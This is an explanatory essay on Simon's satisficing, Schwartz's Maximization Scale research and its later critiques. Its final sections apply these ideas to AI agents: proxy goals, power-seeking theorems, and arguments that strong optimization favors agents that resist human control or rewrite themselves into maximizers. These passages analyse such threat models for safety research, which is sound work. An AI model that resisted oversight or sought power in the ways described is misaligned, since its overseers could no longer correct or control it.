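# Maximizers and satisficers: Schwartz's research on people and the case against maximizing AI agents

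## Where the distinction comes from and what the 2002 studies found

A person who maximizes looks for the best option available, while a person who satisfices decides what would be good enough and takes an option that meets that standard, even though a better one may exist. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed satisficing in the 1950s as an account of how people in general make decisions. In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and five colleagues treated maximizing and satisficing as a personality difference and published a questionnaire to measure it. They reported that people who lean toward maximizing tend to be less happy and more prone to regret. AI safety researchers use the same terms when debating whether an AI agent should pursue its goal without limit. Both uses go back to the theory of rational choice.

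### Simon's alternative to rational choice

Rational choice theory, long the standard account in economics, describes a person who knows the available options, can rank their outcomes consistently, and picks the option that ranks highest. Economists express this ranking with utility, a number for how much the person prefers an outcome to the alternatives. Because people seldom know for certain what an action will lead to, the theory also needs expected utility, which Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one job has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, and another has a certain utility of 4. The expected utility of the risky job is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a person who maximizes expected utility takes it. Philosophers often treat this rule as a standard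 for how people should choose, while classical economists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have often used it to describe how people do choose.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, or that they could. He used chess as an illustration, estimating that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he tried a simpler procedure on two such positions, looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

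In the simpler procedure, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. The person then examines options one at a time and takes the first that clears the boundary. Simon's example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers more. The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are not, so the search is likely to end at some point. A year later Simon named the procedure "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

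Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. He replied, in part, that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers often arrive in sequence and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before the next comes in.

### When each look has a price

*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of when to stop searching, gives an exact solution to a simple version of the seller's problem. Each offer is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Seeing each new offer costs a fixed amount, say 0.02. The seller wants to maximize the accepted offer minus the total cost of looking.

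Suppose the searcher holds an offer of *v*. The next offer will beat it with probability 1 − *v*, by an average of (1 − *v*)/2 when it does, so the expected gain from one more look is (1 − *v*)²/2. At *v* = 0.6 that gain is 0.08, four times the 0.02 cost of looking, so the searcher should continue. At *v* = 0.9 it is 0.005, a quarter of the cost, so the searcher should stop. The gain equals the cost *c* at *v* = 1 − √(2*c*), which is 0.8 when *c* = 0.02. The best rule is therefore to take the first offer of 0.8 or more, whether or not the searcher can go back to earlier offers.

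A searcher who follows this rule looks five times on average, pays 0.10 for the looks, and accepts an offer that averages 0.90, for a net result of 0.80. A searcher who holds out for 0.98 gets a better offer, 0.99 on average, but needs 50 looks on average. Those looks cost 1.00 in total, so the net result is slightly below zero.

Someone who maximizes net of search costs behaves just like a satisficer, who stops searching once an option meets a fixed threshold. They differ in how they set the threshold. In an appendix on the house sale, Simon worked out that the best acceptance price on a given day equals the expected sale price if the seller lets that day pass. To calculate it, the seller needs nearly complete information about future offers. An ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers arrive, without calculating probabilities.

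*Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall* (Bhatia, He and colleagues, 2021) reviews laboratory search experiments in which people seem to use thresholds, though usually lower ones than the formula gives, so they tend to stop too early. In the paper's own two experiments, participants paid between 1 and 50 gems to open each of a set of boxes, which held 100 to 999 gems apiece. Their behavior fitted optimal search once the model allowed for dislike of risk, the mental effort of looking, and occasional slips. Nothing in this work suggests that people in general search too long.

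### Turning a theory of choice into a personality scale

Simon described everyone as a satisficer. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), Schwartz, Ward and colleagues asked whether some people satisfice while others try to maximize. Their question grew out of a conflict between theory and evidence. In rational choice theory, an extra option cannot make anyone worse off, because a person can always ignore it. But Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper had found that shoppers were more likely to buy exotic jam from a choice of 6 than from a choice of 24, and that people who chose from smaller sets were more satisfied with what they picked.

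Schwartz and colleagues proposed that extra options hurt only some people. A satisficer who has already found something good enough can disregard the rest. A maximizer cannot be sure of having the best without examining everything, so each new option adds to the work and to the doubt that remains when the search has to end. The maximizer in the search example takes the effort of looking into account and stops at 0.8, but Schwartz and colleagues define a maximizer as someone who wants the best option there is, without reference to the effort of finding it.

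To tell maximizers from satisficers, the team began with 33 statements about maximizing and 9 about regret, which people rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). After a first trial, they cut these to 17 and 5. Eleven student judges who did not know the hypotheses then sorted the statements by topic, and mostly agreed with the researchers. After collecting answers from 1,747 people in seven samples, the team dropped four more maximizing statements that fitted poorly with the others, leaving the 13 that form the Maximization Scale. A person's score is the average of their answers. One item reads "I never settle for second best." Another is about channel surfing, and a third begins "Renting videos is really difficult."

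The seven samples were four groups of university students, a large group of health professionals at a seminar, travelers at a train station, and people waiting for jury duty. Scores ranged from 1.15 to 6.62, with an average of 3.88. The researchers set no official cutoff between maximizers and satisficers. In *The Tyranny of Choice*, a later article in Scientific American, Schwartz suggested the scale's midpoint of 4 as a rough divide.

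Researchers usually check whether a scale's items belong together with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that normally falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. They often treat .70 as the minimum acceptable value. The 13-item Maximization Scale just passed overall, with an alpha of .71, and ranged from .60 to .73 in the separate samples. A statistical analysis also grouped the items into three clusters, which later researchers treated as separate traits. The three items about high standards, including the one about never settling for second best, had the weakest correlations with the rest of the scale, although they come closest to the definition of a maximizer. Items about struggling to choose a video or flicking between radio stations correlated more strongly with the total score.

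Scores on the scale were fairly stable. Among 102 undergraduates who filled it in four times over nine months, first scores correlated with later scores at between .73 and .82.

### Study 1: maximizing, regret and happiness

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. At 1, they rise together exactly along a line; at −1, one falls exactly along a line as the other rises; at 0, they have no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other.

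Across all the samples, maximizing correlated .52 with scores on the five-item Regret Scale. In the samples where the researchers measured them, it correlated −.25 with happiness and .34 with symptoms of depression. Squaring these correlations shows that maximizing accounts for about 27% of the variance in regret, 6% in happiness and 12% in depression. The link with regret is strong by the standards of personality research. The link with happiness is real but small, and plenty of high scorers are happy.

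The figures also differ a good deal from one group to the next:

| Sample | People | Regret | Happiness | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarthmore students, first group | 82 | .61 | −.21 | .24 |
| Swarthmore students, second group | 72 | .45 | −.34 | .44 |
| UC Riverside students | 100 | .36 | −.17 | .27 |
| University of British Columbia students | 401 | .39 | −.10 | not measured |
| Health professionals | 752 | .46 | −.28 | .31 |
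| Train station travelers | 220 | .50 | −.17 | not measured |

In the largest student group, the correlation between maximizing and happiness was only −.10, which explains 1% of the variance. In two of the smaller student groups, the correlations were −.21 and −.17, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. The overall correlation is stronger because of the health professionals, who make up nearly half of the people with a happiness score. The correlation with depression was more consistent and was significant in all four samples that measured it.

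Maximizing also went with lower self-esteem (−.30 among travelers and −.26 among prospective jurors), less optimism, and less satisfaction with life. Maximizing looks much like perfectionism, and travelers who scored high on maximizing also scored somewhat higher on perfectionism (.25), but perfectionists were no less happy than other people and, if anything, slightly happier. Unhappiness therefore does not seem to go with demanding a great deal of oneself.

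Schwartz and colleagues suspected that maximizing lowers happiness through regret, and tested this with a mediation analysis. If they were right, the link between maximizing and happiness should shrink among people with equal levels of regret. With regret held constant, the coefficient for happiness went from −.25 to −.08, and the one for depression from .34 to .19. The researchers called this partial mediation and advised caution, because regret overlaps with many of the other measures and Study 1 did not manipulate it. The overlap is partly due to wording, since one of the five regret items describes feeling like a failure after a choice that turned out well. The causal order is also open. In Scientific American, Schwartz named worry about future regret as a major reason why people become maximizers, which would put regret before maximizing, and the same correlations fit that order too.

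### Purchases, anagrams and a bargaining game

The remaining studies moved from questionnaires toward behavior. In Study 2, the 401 students from British Columbia answered questions about a recent purchase of either around $5 or around $500. Those with higher maximization scores had spent no more money, but they reported considering more products, taking longer to decide, and thinking more about what else they could have bought. They also felt less positive about the purchase, although the effect was small, with a standardized coefficient of −.16. Generally unhappy people might feel less positive about anything they buy, so the researchers controlled for overall happiness, and a correlation of −.13 remained. These results all depend on memory, and a person who regrets a purchase may remember the decision as longer and harder than it was.

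High scorers in Study 2 also compared themselves with other people more often. Schwartz and colleagues had expected this. A person can decide alone whether a salary or a restaurant meal is good enough, but often has to look at what others have to judge whether it is the best possible.

For Study 3, a laboratory experiment, the researchers recruited 26 maximizers and 28 satisficers from the top and bottom thirds of scores in a class of 82 students at UC Riverside. Each participant spent 15 minutes solving anagrams beside another student, who was secretly working for the experimenters and solved either about twice as many or about half as many as the participant. Before and after the task, participants rated their own ability at anagrams from 1 to 7 and filled in a mood questionnaire.

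Maximizers' ratings of their own ability fell by 1.71 points on average when they worked beside a faster peer, but hardly changed beside a slower one. Satisficers' ratings fell by 0.79 beside a faster peer, and the difference between their two conditions was not significant. Negative mood followed the same pattern. However, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the groups differ, which requires comparing them directly. Beside a faster peer, maximizers and satisficers did not differ significantly in self-rated ability, and the difference in negative mood came close to the usual threshold for significance without reaching it. Positive mood showed no reliable differences between the groups. With 54 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could have missed a real difference of moderate size. It provides only suggestive evidence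 that maximizers are more sensitive to comparison with peers.

Study 4 was designed to produce regret. In it, 84 Swarthmore students played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. The students proposed how to divide sums between $8 and $15, and a computer played the other role. The researchers told the students that the computer's answers simulated those of earlier players, but they had programmed the smallest offer it would accept to vary roughly at random between 13% and 57% of the sum. In the standard version, a proposer can learn from a refusal that an offer was too low, but never learns that an offer was too generous. In the modified version, the computer also revealed the smallest offer the other player would have accepted, so a student who had offered $5 could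 learn that $3 would have been enough. If maximizers are especially prone to regret, this information should change how they play and reduce their enjoyment of the result.

Maximizers (here, people who scored in the upper half) offered less than half of the money in 36% of rounds in the standard version and 48% when they knew the game would reveal the minimum. For satisficers, the share fell from 39% to 32%, which nobody had predicted. Maximizers were also less satisfied with their results overall, whether or not the game revealed the minimum.

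However, the central prediction about feelings failed, because revealing the minimum did not make maximizers especially dissatisfied. In rounds that ended in a deal, the correlation between maximizing and satisfaction was −.30 when the minimum was revealed and −.28 when it was not. The researchers suggested that maximizers had protected themselves by making lower offers, which left them less to regret. That may be right, but they proposed it after the fact, and the one study designed to show regret at work did not show it in how people felt. Oddly, high scorers were less pleased than others when their offers succeeded, but about equally displeased when their offers failed.

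### The authors' explanations and caveats

Schwartz and colleagues thought that maximizers might get better results by objective measures and still feel worse about them. Two of their reasons, regret and social comparison, have some support in the four studies. The others were conjectures. People adapt to what they have, so almost any purchase pleases less after a while than its buyer expected. This should affect maximizers more, because they expect more and have put more time into choosing. The researchers compared the effort of searching to a debt that the buyer pays off while the purchase still gives pleasure, so a maximizer has more of it left if the pleasure fades early.

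Schwartz and his colleagues proposed that self-blame links disappointment to depression. People who are unhappy with what they chose can blame the world if they had only two options, but have only themselves to blame if they had two hundred. Psychologists had already linked depression to the habit of explaining failures by one's own shortcomings. On this view, maximizing does the most harm when there are many options, but the four studies did not test this because none of them varied the number of options people had.

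Throughout the paper, Schwartz and his colleagues assumed that maximizing leads to unhappiness, but they acknowledged that unhappiness could instead lead to maximizing. Unhappy people are likely to find many of their choices disappointing. They may blame the choices, try harder to choose well the next time, and so become maximizers. The two processes could also reinforce each other.

Schwartz and his colleagues doubted that anyone maximizes in every domain. They supposed, for example, that nobody looks for the prettiest stamp to put on a tax return. A high score might therefore reflect either high standards in general or a tendency to seek the best in more domains, and they could not tell which from their data. They also left open whether maximizers consistently act differently from satisficers when they make real choices, or only feel differently about those choices.

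Schwartz and his colleagues thought maximizing might sometimes be worthwhile. A seriously ill patient who searches hard for the best treatment may do better than one who accepts the first adequate option. Refusing to settle might also drive people to achieve things that others never do, although the researchers knew of no evidence on this yet. They were more doubtful about maximizing in consumption, where the whole point is satisfaction, so a better product that pleases its owner less is hard to count as a gain.

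## Later surveys and behavioural studies: what the scale measures and whether maximizers fare worse

The 2002 studies used each person's overall score. From 2008 onward, psychologists examined the 13 items separately and found that the link between maximizing and unhappiness depended heavily on which items they counted. Several teams then built their own scales, partly because they disagreed about what maximizing is.

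### Three parts in one score

The first detailed examination came from a team that included Schwartz and another of the original researchers, Andrew Ward. Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues (2008), in *A short form of the Maximization Scale*, gathered ten existing samples, 5,200 people in all, from the United States, Canada, Italy and China. They again found three clusters of items, and gave names to the two that had none:

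- High standards (three items) is about wanting the best, as in "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself."
- Alternative search (six items) is about continuing to look through options, for example by checking other radio stations while a tolerable song is playing.
- Decision difficulty (four items) is about finding it hard to choose a gift, a video, clothes, or the wording of a letter.

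The team then compared each part with four measures: regret, depression, happiness and optimism. The average correlation with worse scores on these measures was .25 for decision difficulty, .23 for alternative search and only .08 for high standards. People with high standards reported more regret, but they were not noticeably less happy or more depressed. The largest sample, with 1,725 people and an average score of 3.88, appears to consist of the 2002 data, so the evidence is not entirely new.

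Two very different people can get the same score. Suppose Anna insists on the best but decides easily. She answers 7 to each of the three high-standards items, 4 to each of the six search items and 2 to each of the four difficulty items, for a total of 21 + 24 + 8 = 53. Ben doesn't much mind what he gets but agonizes over choosing it. He answers 3 on high standards, 4 on search and 5 on difficulty, for a total of 9 + 24 + 20 = 53. Both average 4.08, just above the midpoint of 4 that Schwartz suggested as a rough divide, so a researcher would call both of them maximizers.

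The scale also gives its three parts unequal weight in the total score, because ten of the 13 items concern search or difficulty. Nenkov and colleagues recommended a six-item version with two items for each part, and advised researchers to report the parts separately. But two items make a noisy measure. The short version's alpha averaged .47 overall and .36 for alternative search, far below the usual minimum of .70, and such noise tends to make correlations look smaller than they are.

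Average scores differed little by country. The Italian sample averaged 4.18 and the Chinese sample 4.20, both within the range of the American samples (3.46 to 4.57). Similar averages do not show that maximizing is associated with the same feelings in each country.

### A scale for wanting the best

In the same issue of the journal, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) raised a more basic objection in *Are maximizers really unhappy?* They argued that if a maximizer is someone who pursues the best option, a questionnaire about maximizing should cover that, not writing letters or daydreaming about a different life. They kept the three high-standards items and added six new ones, including "I am a maximizer" and "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes." These nine items form the Maximizing Tendency Scale.

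Diab and colleagues gave both questionnaires to students at an American university and analyzed complete answers from 191 of them. On the old scale, maximizing correlated with lower life satisfaction (−.24), more neuroticism (.24) and more indecisiveness (.30). On the new one, these correlations were close to zero (.04, .01 and .05). Only regret still correlated with maximizing, and less strongly than on the old scale (.27 instead of .45). They concluded that maximizers may be just as happy as satisficers, and that the earlier result may have come from poor measurement.

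With 191 students, a correlation of .04 is compatible with a true value from about −.10 to .18. This is strong evidence against a link as large as the one found with the old scale, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

Diab and colleagues also checked whether their scale predicted what people do. They described five situations, such as finding the right car at the right price but in the wrong color, and asked students whether they would buy it, wait a month or drive to other dealers. They also asked how much searching the students had done before past decisions, such as choosing a college or an apartment. The new scale predicted the answers better than the old one on every comparison. For past searching, its correlation was .21, against .08 for the old scale. But the students were describing their own behavior, sometimes in imaginary cases, and a person who likes to think "I never settle"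 may well give answers that fit that self-image.

### Counting card draws

Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing tendency*, reached nearly the opposite view of what maximizing is. They studied several large groups of students at Ohio State University. High standards and decision difficulty were almost uncorrelated (.06), which makes it hard to defend adding them into one score. The Maximizing Tendency Scale correlated .90 with the three high-standards items, partly because it contains them, so the two are nearly the same measure.

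High standards correlated .38 with happiness in a group of 112 students and .40 with self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can handle life's demands, among 428 others. The researchers counted the correlation with optimism as further support, but it was only .10, or 1% of the variance. Higher search and difficulty scores were each associated with lower self-efficacy and more procrastination.

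The team then ran an experiment in which 124 students played a gambling game for points, with $50 for the top 5%. In each of five rounds, a student saw two decks of cards on a screen and could draw as many practice cards as they liked from each before choosing the deck to play for points. A maximizer should want to know more before choosing, so the researchers counted practice draws. Students with higher scores on alternative search drew more practice cards (.32), as did those with higher scores on decision difficulty (.28). High standards (.09) and the Maximizing Tendency Scale (.05) did not predict the number of draws.

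Rim and colleagues inferred that the definition of maximizing should not include high standards. Their experiment has the advantage of recording what people did, but practice draws are ambiguous evidence. A student may keep drawing to find the better deck or because they cannot bring themselves to choose, and the correlation with decision difficulty fits both explanations. Students who want the best may also have sensibly judged that about fifteen draws were enough for a game with a small chance of winning $50.

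The same researchers also estimated how precisely each questionnaire measures people at different levels of the trait. Apart from the difficulty items, the scales were much less precise for roughly the top sixth of people. Those scales are therefore worst at telling apart strong maximizers, the people the theory is about.

### Is a satisficer just a low scorer?

In all of this work, a satisficer was someone who disagreed with statements about maximizing. Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012) tried asking about satisficing directly in *The Maximization Inventory*. They cut an initial 104 statements to 34, which form separate scales for satisficing, alternative search and decision difficulty. They did not include a scale for high standards.

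Among 370 students, scores on the satisficing scale were unrelated to decision difficulty (.08) and rose slightly with alternative search (.28). Both correlations should have been negative if satisficing were simply the opposite of maximizing. Satisficing also correlated with happiness (.44) and optimism (.31). Turner and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat satisficing as a trait in its own right.

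The wording of the items makes that conclusion less secure. "Good things can happen even when things don't go right at first" expresses optimism, and "I accept that life often has uncertainty" expresses tolerance of uncertainty. Neither describes taking the first acceptable option, which is what Simon meant by satisficing, and it's no surprise that cheerful people agree with them. The search scale has the reverse fault, because one of its items, "I will continue shopping for an item until it reaches all of my criteria", describes someone following Simon's rule with a demanding threshold.

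### Schwartz's reply, and the question of indecisiveness

Schwartz and the psychologist Nathan Cheek answered the critics in a 2016 review that compared 11 scales. *What does it mean to maximize?* (Cheek and Goebel, 2020) summarizes the review's proposed model, which has two components: the goal of making the best possible choice, and the strategy of looking for many alternatives and comparing them. A maximizer uses the strategy to pursue the goal. Someone who wants the best phone and buys the one at the top of a magazine's ranking has the goal but not the strategy, and so would not count as a maximizer.

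In this model, decision difficulty and regret are possible causes or results of maximizing, not parts of it. A person choosing among three options, one of them plainly better, can maximize without any difficulty. If difficulty is part of the definition, researchers also can't test whether maximizing makes decisions harder, because the maximizing score already includes difficulty. The model also separates high standards from the desire for the best, since a satisficer can set a very high threshold and still stop as soon as an option meets it.

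The reply was a substantial concession. On Schwartz's revised account, four of the 13 original items measure something other than maximizing, and much of the evidence that maximizers are unhappy had come from those items.

Cheek and Goebel then asked what the difficulty items do measure. Psychologists already called difficulty in deciding "indecisiveness", and a separate literature had linked it to anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. Cheek and Goebel gave Turner's difficulty scale and an existing indecisiveness scale to two online groups of American adults, one of 336 people and one of 279. Scores on the two scales correlated at .85 and .89, or .93 and .95 after a standard correction for measurement error, so for practical purposes the two questionnaires measure one trait. Previous researchers had usually found correlations of .40 to .63, mostly using the old difficulty items, which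 are few and depend on situations such as renting a video.

In the larger group, wanting the best had almost no correlation with finding decisions difficult (−.01). The smaller group also completed the original Maximization Scale, and their total scores correlated .45 with indecisiveness and .37 with a seven-item scale for wanting the best. A high score on the original scale, which the 2002 studies used, was therefore at least as good a sign of indecision as of the goal that defines a maximizer.

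Even the seven-item scale may not measure only that goal. It correlated .50 with perfectionism but .59 with "excellentism", which means aiming for very good results that need not be perfect. Cheek and Goebel acknowledged that the scale may partly measure high standards, which satisficers can also have.

The correlations from these student and online samples look quite different depending on the part of maximizing and on the outcome:

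| Outcome and source | People | High standards or wanting the best | Alternative search | Decision difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, Rim and colleagues | 112 | .38 | not significant | not significant |
| Happiness, Turner and colleagues | 370 | not measured | .12 | .05 |
| Optimism, Turner and colleagues | 370 | not measured | −.07 | −.41 |
| Self-efficacy, Rim and colleagues | 428 | .40 | −.21 | −.30 |
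| Regret, Cheek and Goebel | 279 | −.04 | .23 | .69 |

The happiness rows do not support the conclusion that indecision explains all the unhappiness. In the two Ohio State samples, people who found decisions difficult were less optimistic and less sure of themselves, yet about as happy as anyone else. These results better fit the suggestion in *An item response theory and factor analytic examination of two prominent maximizing tendency scales* (Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues, 2012) that maximizers may not be unhappy in general but tend to be distressed when they have to make a decision.

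### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis can settle a dispute among small studies by combining their results. In *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) combined 683 effect sizes from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people. They took it as established that maximizers have lower well-being, and looked for conditions that widen or narrow the gap.

They expected the gap between maximizers and satisficers to depend on whether circumstances direct people's attention to the process of choosing or to the outcome, and on how complex the choice is. As expected, maximizers consistently fared better relative to satisficers when conditions favored attention to the process. The results for complexity were mixed, and only some aspects of it widened the gap. This fits poorly with the original theory, which attributed the gap to an excess of options.

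With a sample of 47,245 people, chance is an unlikely explanation for an overall pattern. The measurement problem remains, because a pooled estimate can combine measures of indecision from some papers with measures of high standards from others. The 683 effects are also not independent pieces of evidence, since there are more than six per paper and many must come from the same respondents. When a condition seems to protect maximizers, the studies with that condition may also differ from the rest in other ways.

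Most of this evidence also comes from questionnaires that people filled in only once, so it cannot show which way the causation runs. *Choosing to be happy?* used repeated surveys of a large national sample, so it could measure maximizing before well-being. Older adults were less likely than younger ones to report maximizing, and this was associated with the better well-being they reported two years later, even after adjusting for demographic differences and negative life events. This order makes it harder to argue that the later mood produced the earlier answers, but a lasting trait such as indecisiveness could still produce both.

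### What maximizers do and what they get

In 2006 Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz reported on college students looking for jobs in their final year. Their paper is the main source for the idea that maximizers do better but feel worse. According to Nenkov and colleagues, students with maximizing tendencies pursued more openings and got starting salaries almost 20% higher than those of satisficers. But they were less satisfied with the outcome, and the search left them more pessimistic, stressed, overwhelmed and depressed.

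The seller's problem would predict part of this, since holding out brings a better offer but takes more searching, which for a student means applications, interviews and months of uncertainty. Evan Polman suggested in 2010 that searching widely also brings more outcomes of both kinds, good and bad. Someone who applies for more jobs receives more offers and more rejections, and if rejections hurt more than offers please, the extra effort can leave them feeling worse overall.

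The effort of searching does not so easily explain why maximizing students would be less pleased with their jobs once they had them. They may have learned more about the jobs they gave up, or they may have been hard to please whatever job they took. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not assign students to maximize. The Maximization Scale also leaves it unclear which part of the trait went with higher pay and which with feeling worse. Perhaps ambitious students earned more, indecisive students felt worse, and the total score put both among the maximizers.

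Other findings on jobs and colleges point the other way. Diab and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Craig Crossley and Scott Highhouse, who is also one of Diab's co-authors. In that study, people who had searched for work carefully and deliberately were more satisfied with their jobs than people who had relied on intuition or searched haphazardly. They also cite a 1999 experiment in which researchers had some high school students choose a college using a decision aid that required them to weigh each college's attributes. Those students were happier with their final choice than a control group. Because the researchers intervened, this is better evidence about cause than a correlation. It shows that comparing options carefully need not spoil the choice, but not that an open-ended search for the best is harmless.

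Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese came closer to testing maximizing itself. In experiments they published in 2014, they prompted people to compare options and aim for the best. When these participants made later choices, they reported more regret and less satisfaction, and were more likely to return a product or switch to another. Because the experiments induced the maximizing, an indecisive temperament can't explain the difference. But a prompt changes how people approach a few decisions in one sitting, and regret about a product is very different from the lasting unhappiness that Schwartz and colleagues had in mind.

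## The comparison with AI agents and the formal arguments

Researchers who debate maximizing AI agents make little use of this work on people. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, both treat satisficing mathematically. Both credit the idea to Simon, and neither cites Schwartz. (This Turner is a computer scientist, not the psychologist behind the Maximization Inventory.)

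Schwartz appears instead in online essays about human choice, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* and David Althaus's *In praise of maximizing with some caveats* (2015). GreaterWrong's *Satisficer*, an index of posts from the forum LessWrong, lists Althaus's essay next to several about AI agents. The writing on human choice and the writing on AI agents mostly just share vocabulary.

Holden Karnofsky's *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) comes closer to connecting them. Karnofsky argues that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is dangerous for anyone who isn't sure they picked the right thing. The essay is about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and it mentions AI only in an aside. Members disagree about what counts as good and have no reliable way to measure it. Karnofsky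 fears that some would break promises or mislead donors if they maximized without reservation, but thinks most avoid this because they are moderate people with mixed values.

Karnofsky's worry is closer to the argument about AI than Schwartz's is. Schwartz's maximizer may well end up with the better job, but is the one who suffers, through regret. A maximizing agent might also do well by its own measure, but it would harm other people, either because the measure was wrong or because the agent took resources they needed. This argument doesn't depend on regret or on indecision, which may explain much of the disputed link between maximizing and unhappiness. The definitions also differ. A person counts as a maximizer by scoring high on a questionnaire, while a maximizing agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

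The comparison does hold in one respect. A shopper who considers only a product's quality ignores the effort of searching, just as an agent that pursues only its proxy ignores whatever its designers forgot to include. But the shopper feels that effort and can stop, while the agent has no reason to respond to anything its proxy omits.

### Why a nearly correct target can fail

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI agent, so they give it a proxy goal. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

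A proxy that guides ordinary actions well can fail for extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, discusses this under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it as a target. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone should expect some disappointment, because the chosen players will stand out more in height than in ability, but this error is mild and the coach can allow for it. A worse error occurs at extreme heights, where height and ability no longer go together, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk.

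If a proxy score is nearly right for every available plan, an agent that maximizes it will choose a plan nearly as good as the best one. Suppose each plan's proxy score is within 1 point of its true value, and the best plan has a true value of 50. That plan's proxy score is at least 49. The agent picks a plan that scores at least as high, and the true value of its choice is therefore at least 48. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that, in general, if the error is at most ε for every plan, the chosen plan's true value is at most 2ε below that of the best plan. But designers can check the proxy only on the plans they think of, and optimization may lead the agent to others.

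The dispute is therefore about how inaccurate proxies are for extreme plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. If the designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, it can improve on the present state of affairs with a far less detailed proxy. The paper proves that such a proxy exists, but not that designers will find it.

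*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also argues that strong optimization favors agents that resist human control. An agent that keeps running and becomes more capable has more ways to score highly on any proxy, and human control removes some of them. If the argument is right, designers need a way to make an agent optimize less, and a threshold is the obvious candidate.

### What a threshold leaves open

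A satisficing agent accepts any action whose expected utility meets a set threshold. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes such an agent that values paperclips and has a threshold of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the definition also allows a plan to seize every factory on Earth, since that meets the threshold too.

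A satisficing agent's behavior depends on how it picks among acceptable actions, and definitions differ on this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for safety research, describes an agent that takes the first acceptable action it finds, much like Simon's house seller. The seller doesn't control the order in which buyers arrive, but an AI agent generates its own options, so its safety depends on how it searches. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficing agent picks at random among all the acceptable options, so its safety depends on how many of them are harmful, and a high threshold may leave only harmful ones.

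A threshold on expected utility also permits wild gambles. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips is worth 10 paperclips on average. This gamble passes the threshold of 9, although it will almost certainly produce nothing.

Armstrong mainly argues that a satisficing agent able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximizing agent. In the same position, a maximizing agent obtains at least as much expected utility as a satisficing one, so if any strategy passes the threshold, becoming a maximizing agent generally does too. Becoming one may also be easier than working out a complicated plan. Readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. They were right, because the argument shows only that the agent would find the change acceptable, not that it would prefer it, so the post's title is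 too strong.

In some cases, however, a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. In one reader's example, Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, so her expected total would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets it. An agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could avoid the rewrite, but in this game it would act just as a maximizer does.

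### Goals with a ceiling

Designers could instead cap the agent's utility, for example by setting it to 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a maximizing agent would still have no reason to stop. After making ten paperclips, it might be 99% sure that at least ten exist, so its expected utility would be 0.99. A recount might raise this to 0.999, and spare paperclips, guards or better measuring instruments might raise it further. If the agent can never be completely certain, it always has something left to gain.

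In the search-cost example, the searcher stops because each look has a cost. A capped agent would also stop if its utility included a penalty for effort and resources, once the penalty for another check outweighed the benefit. But the penalty would also have to cover everything people care about losing. If it left out some kinds of damage, the agent could save effort by taking a harmful shortcut.

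### A theorem about seeking power

Turner and Tadepalli prove that many decision rules, including satisficing, tend to favor options that keep more outcomes available, which they call seeking power. In their Pac-Man example, the agent can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizing agent goes right in four of the six, because two of the three outcomes are on the right.

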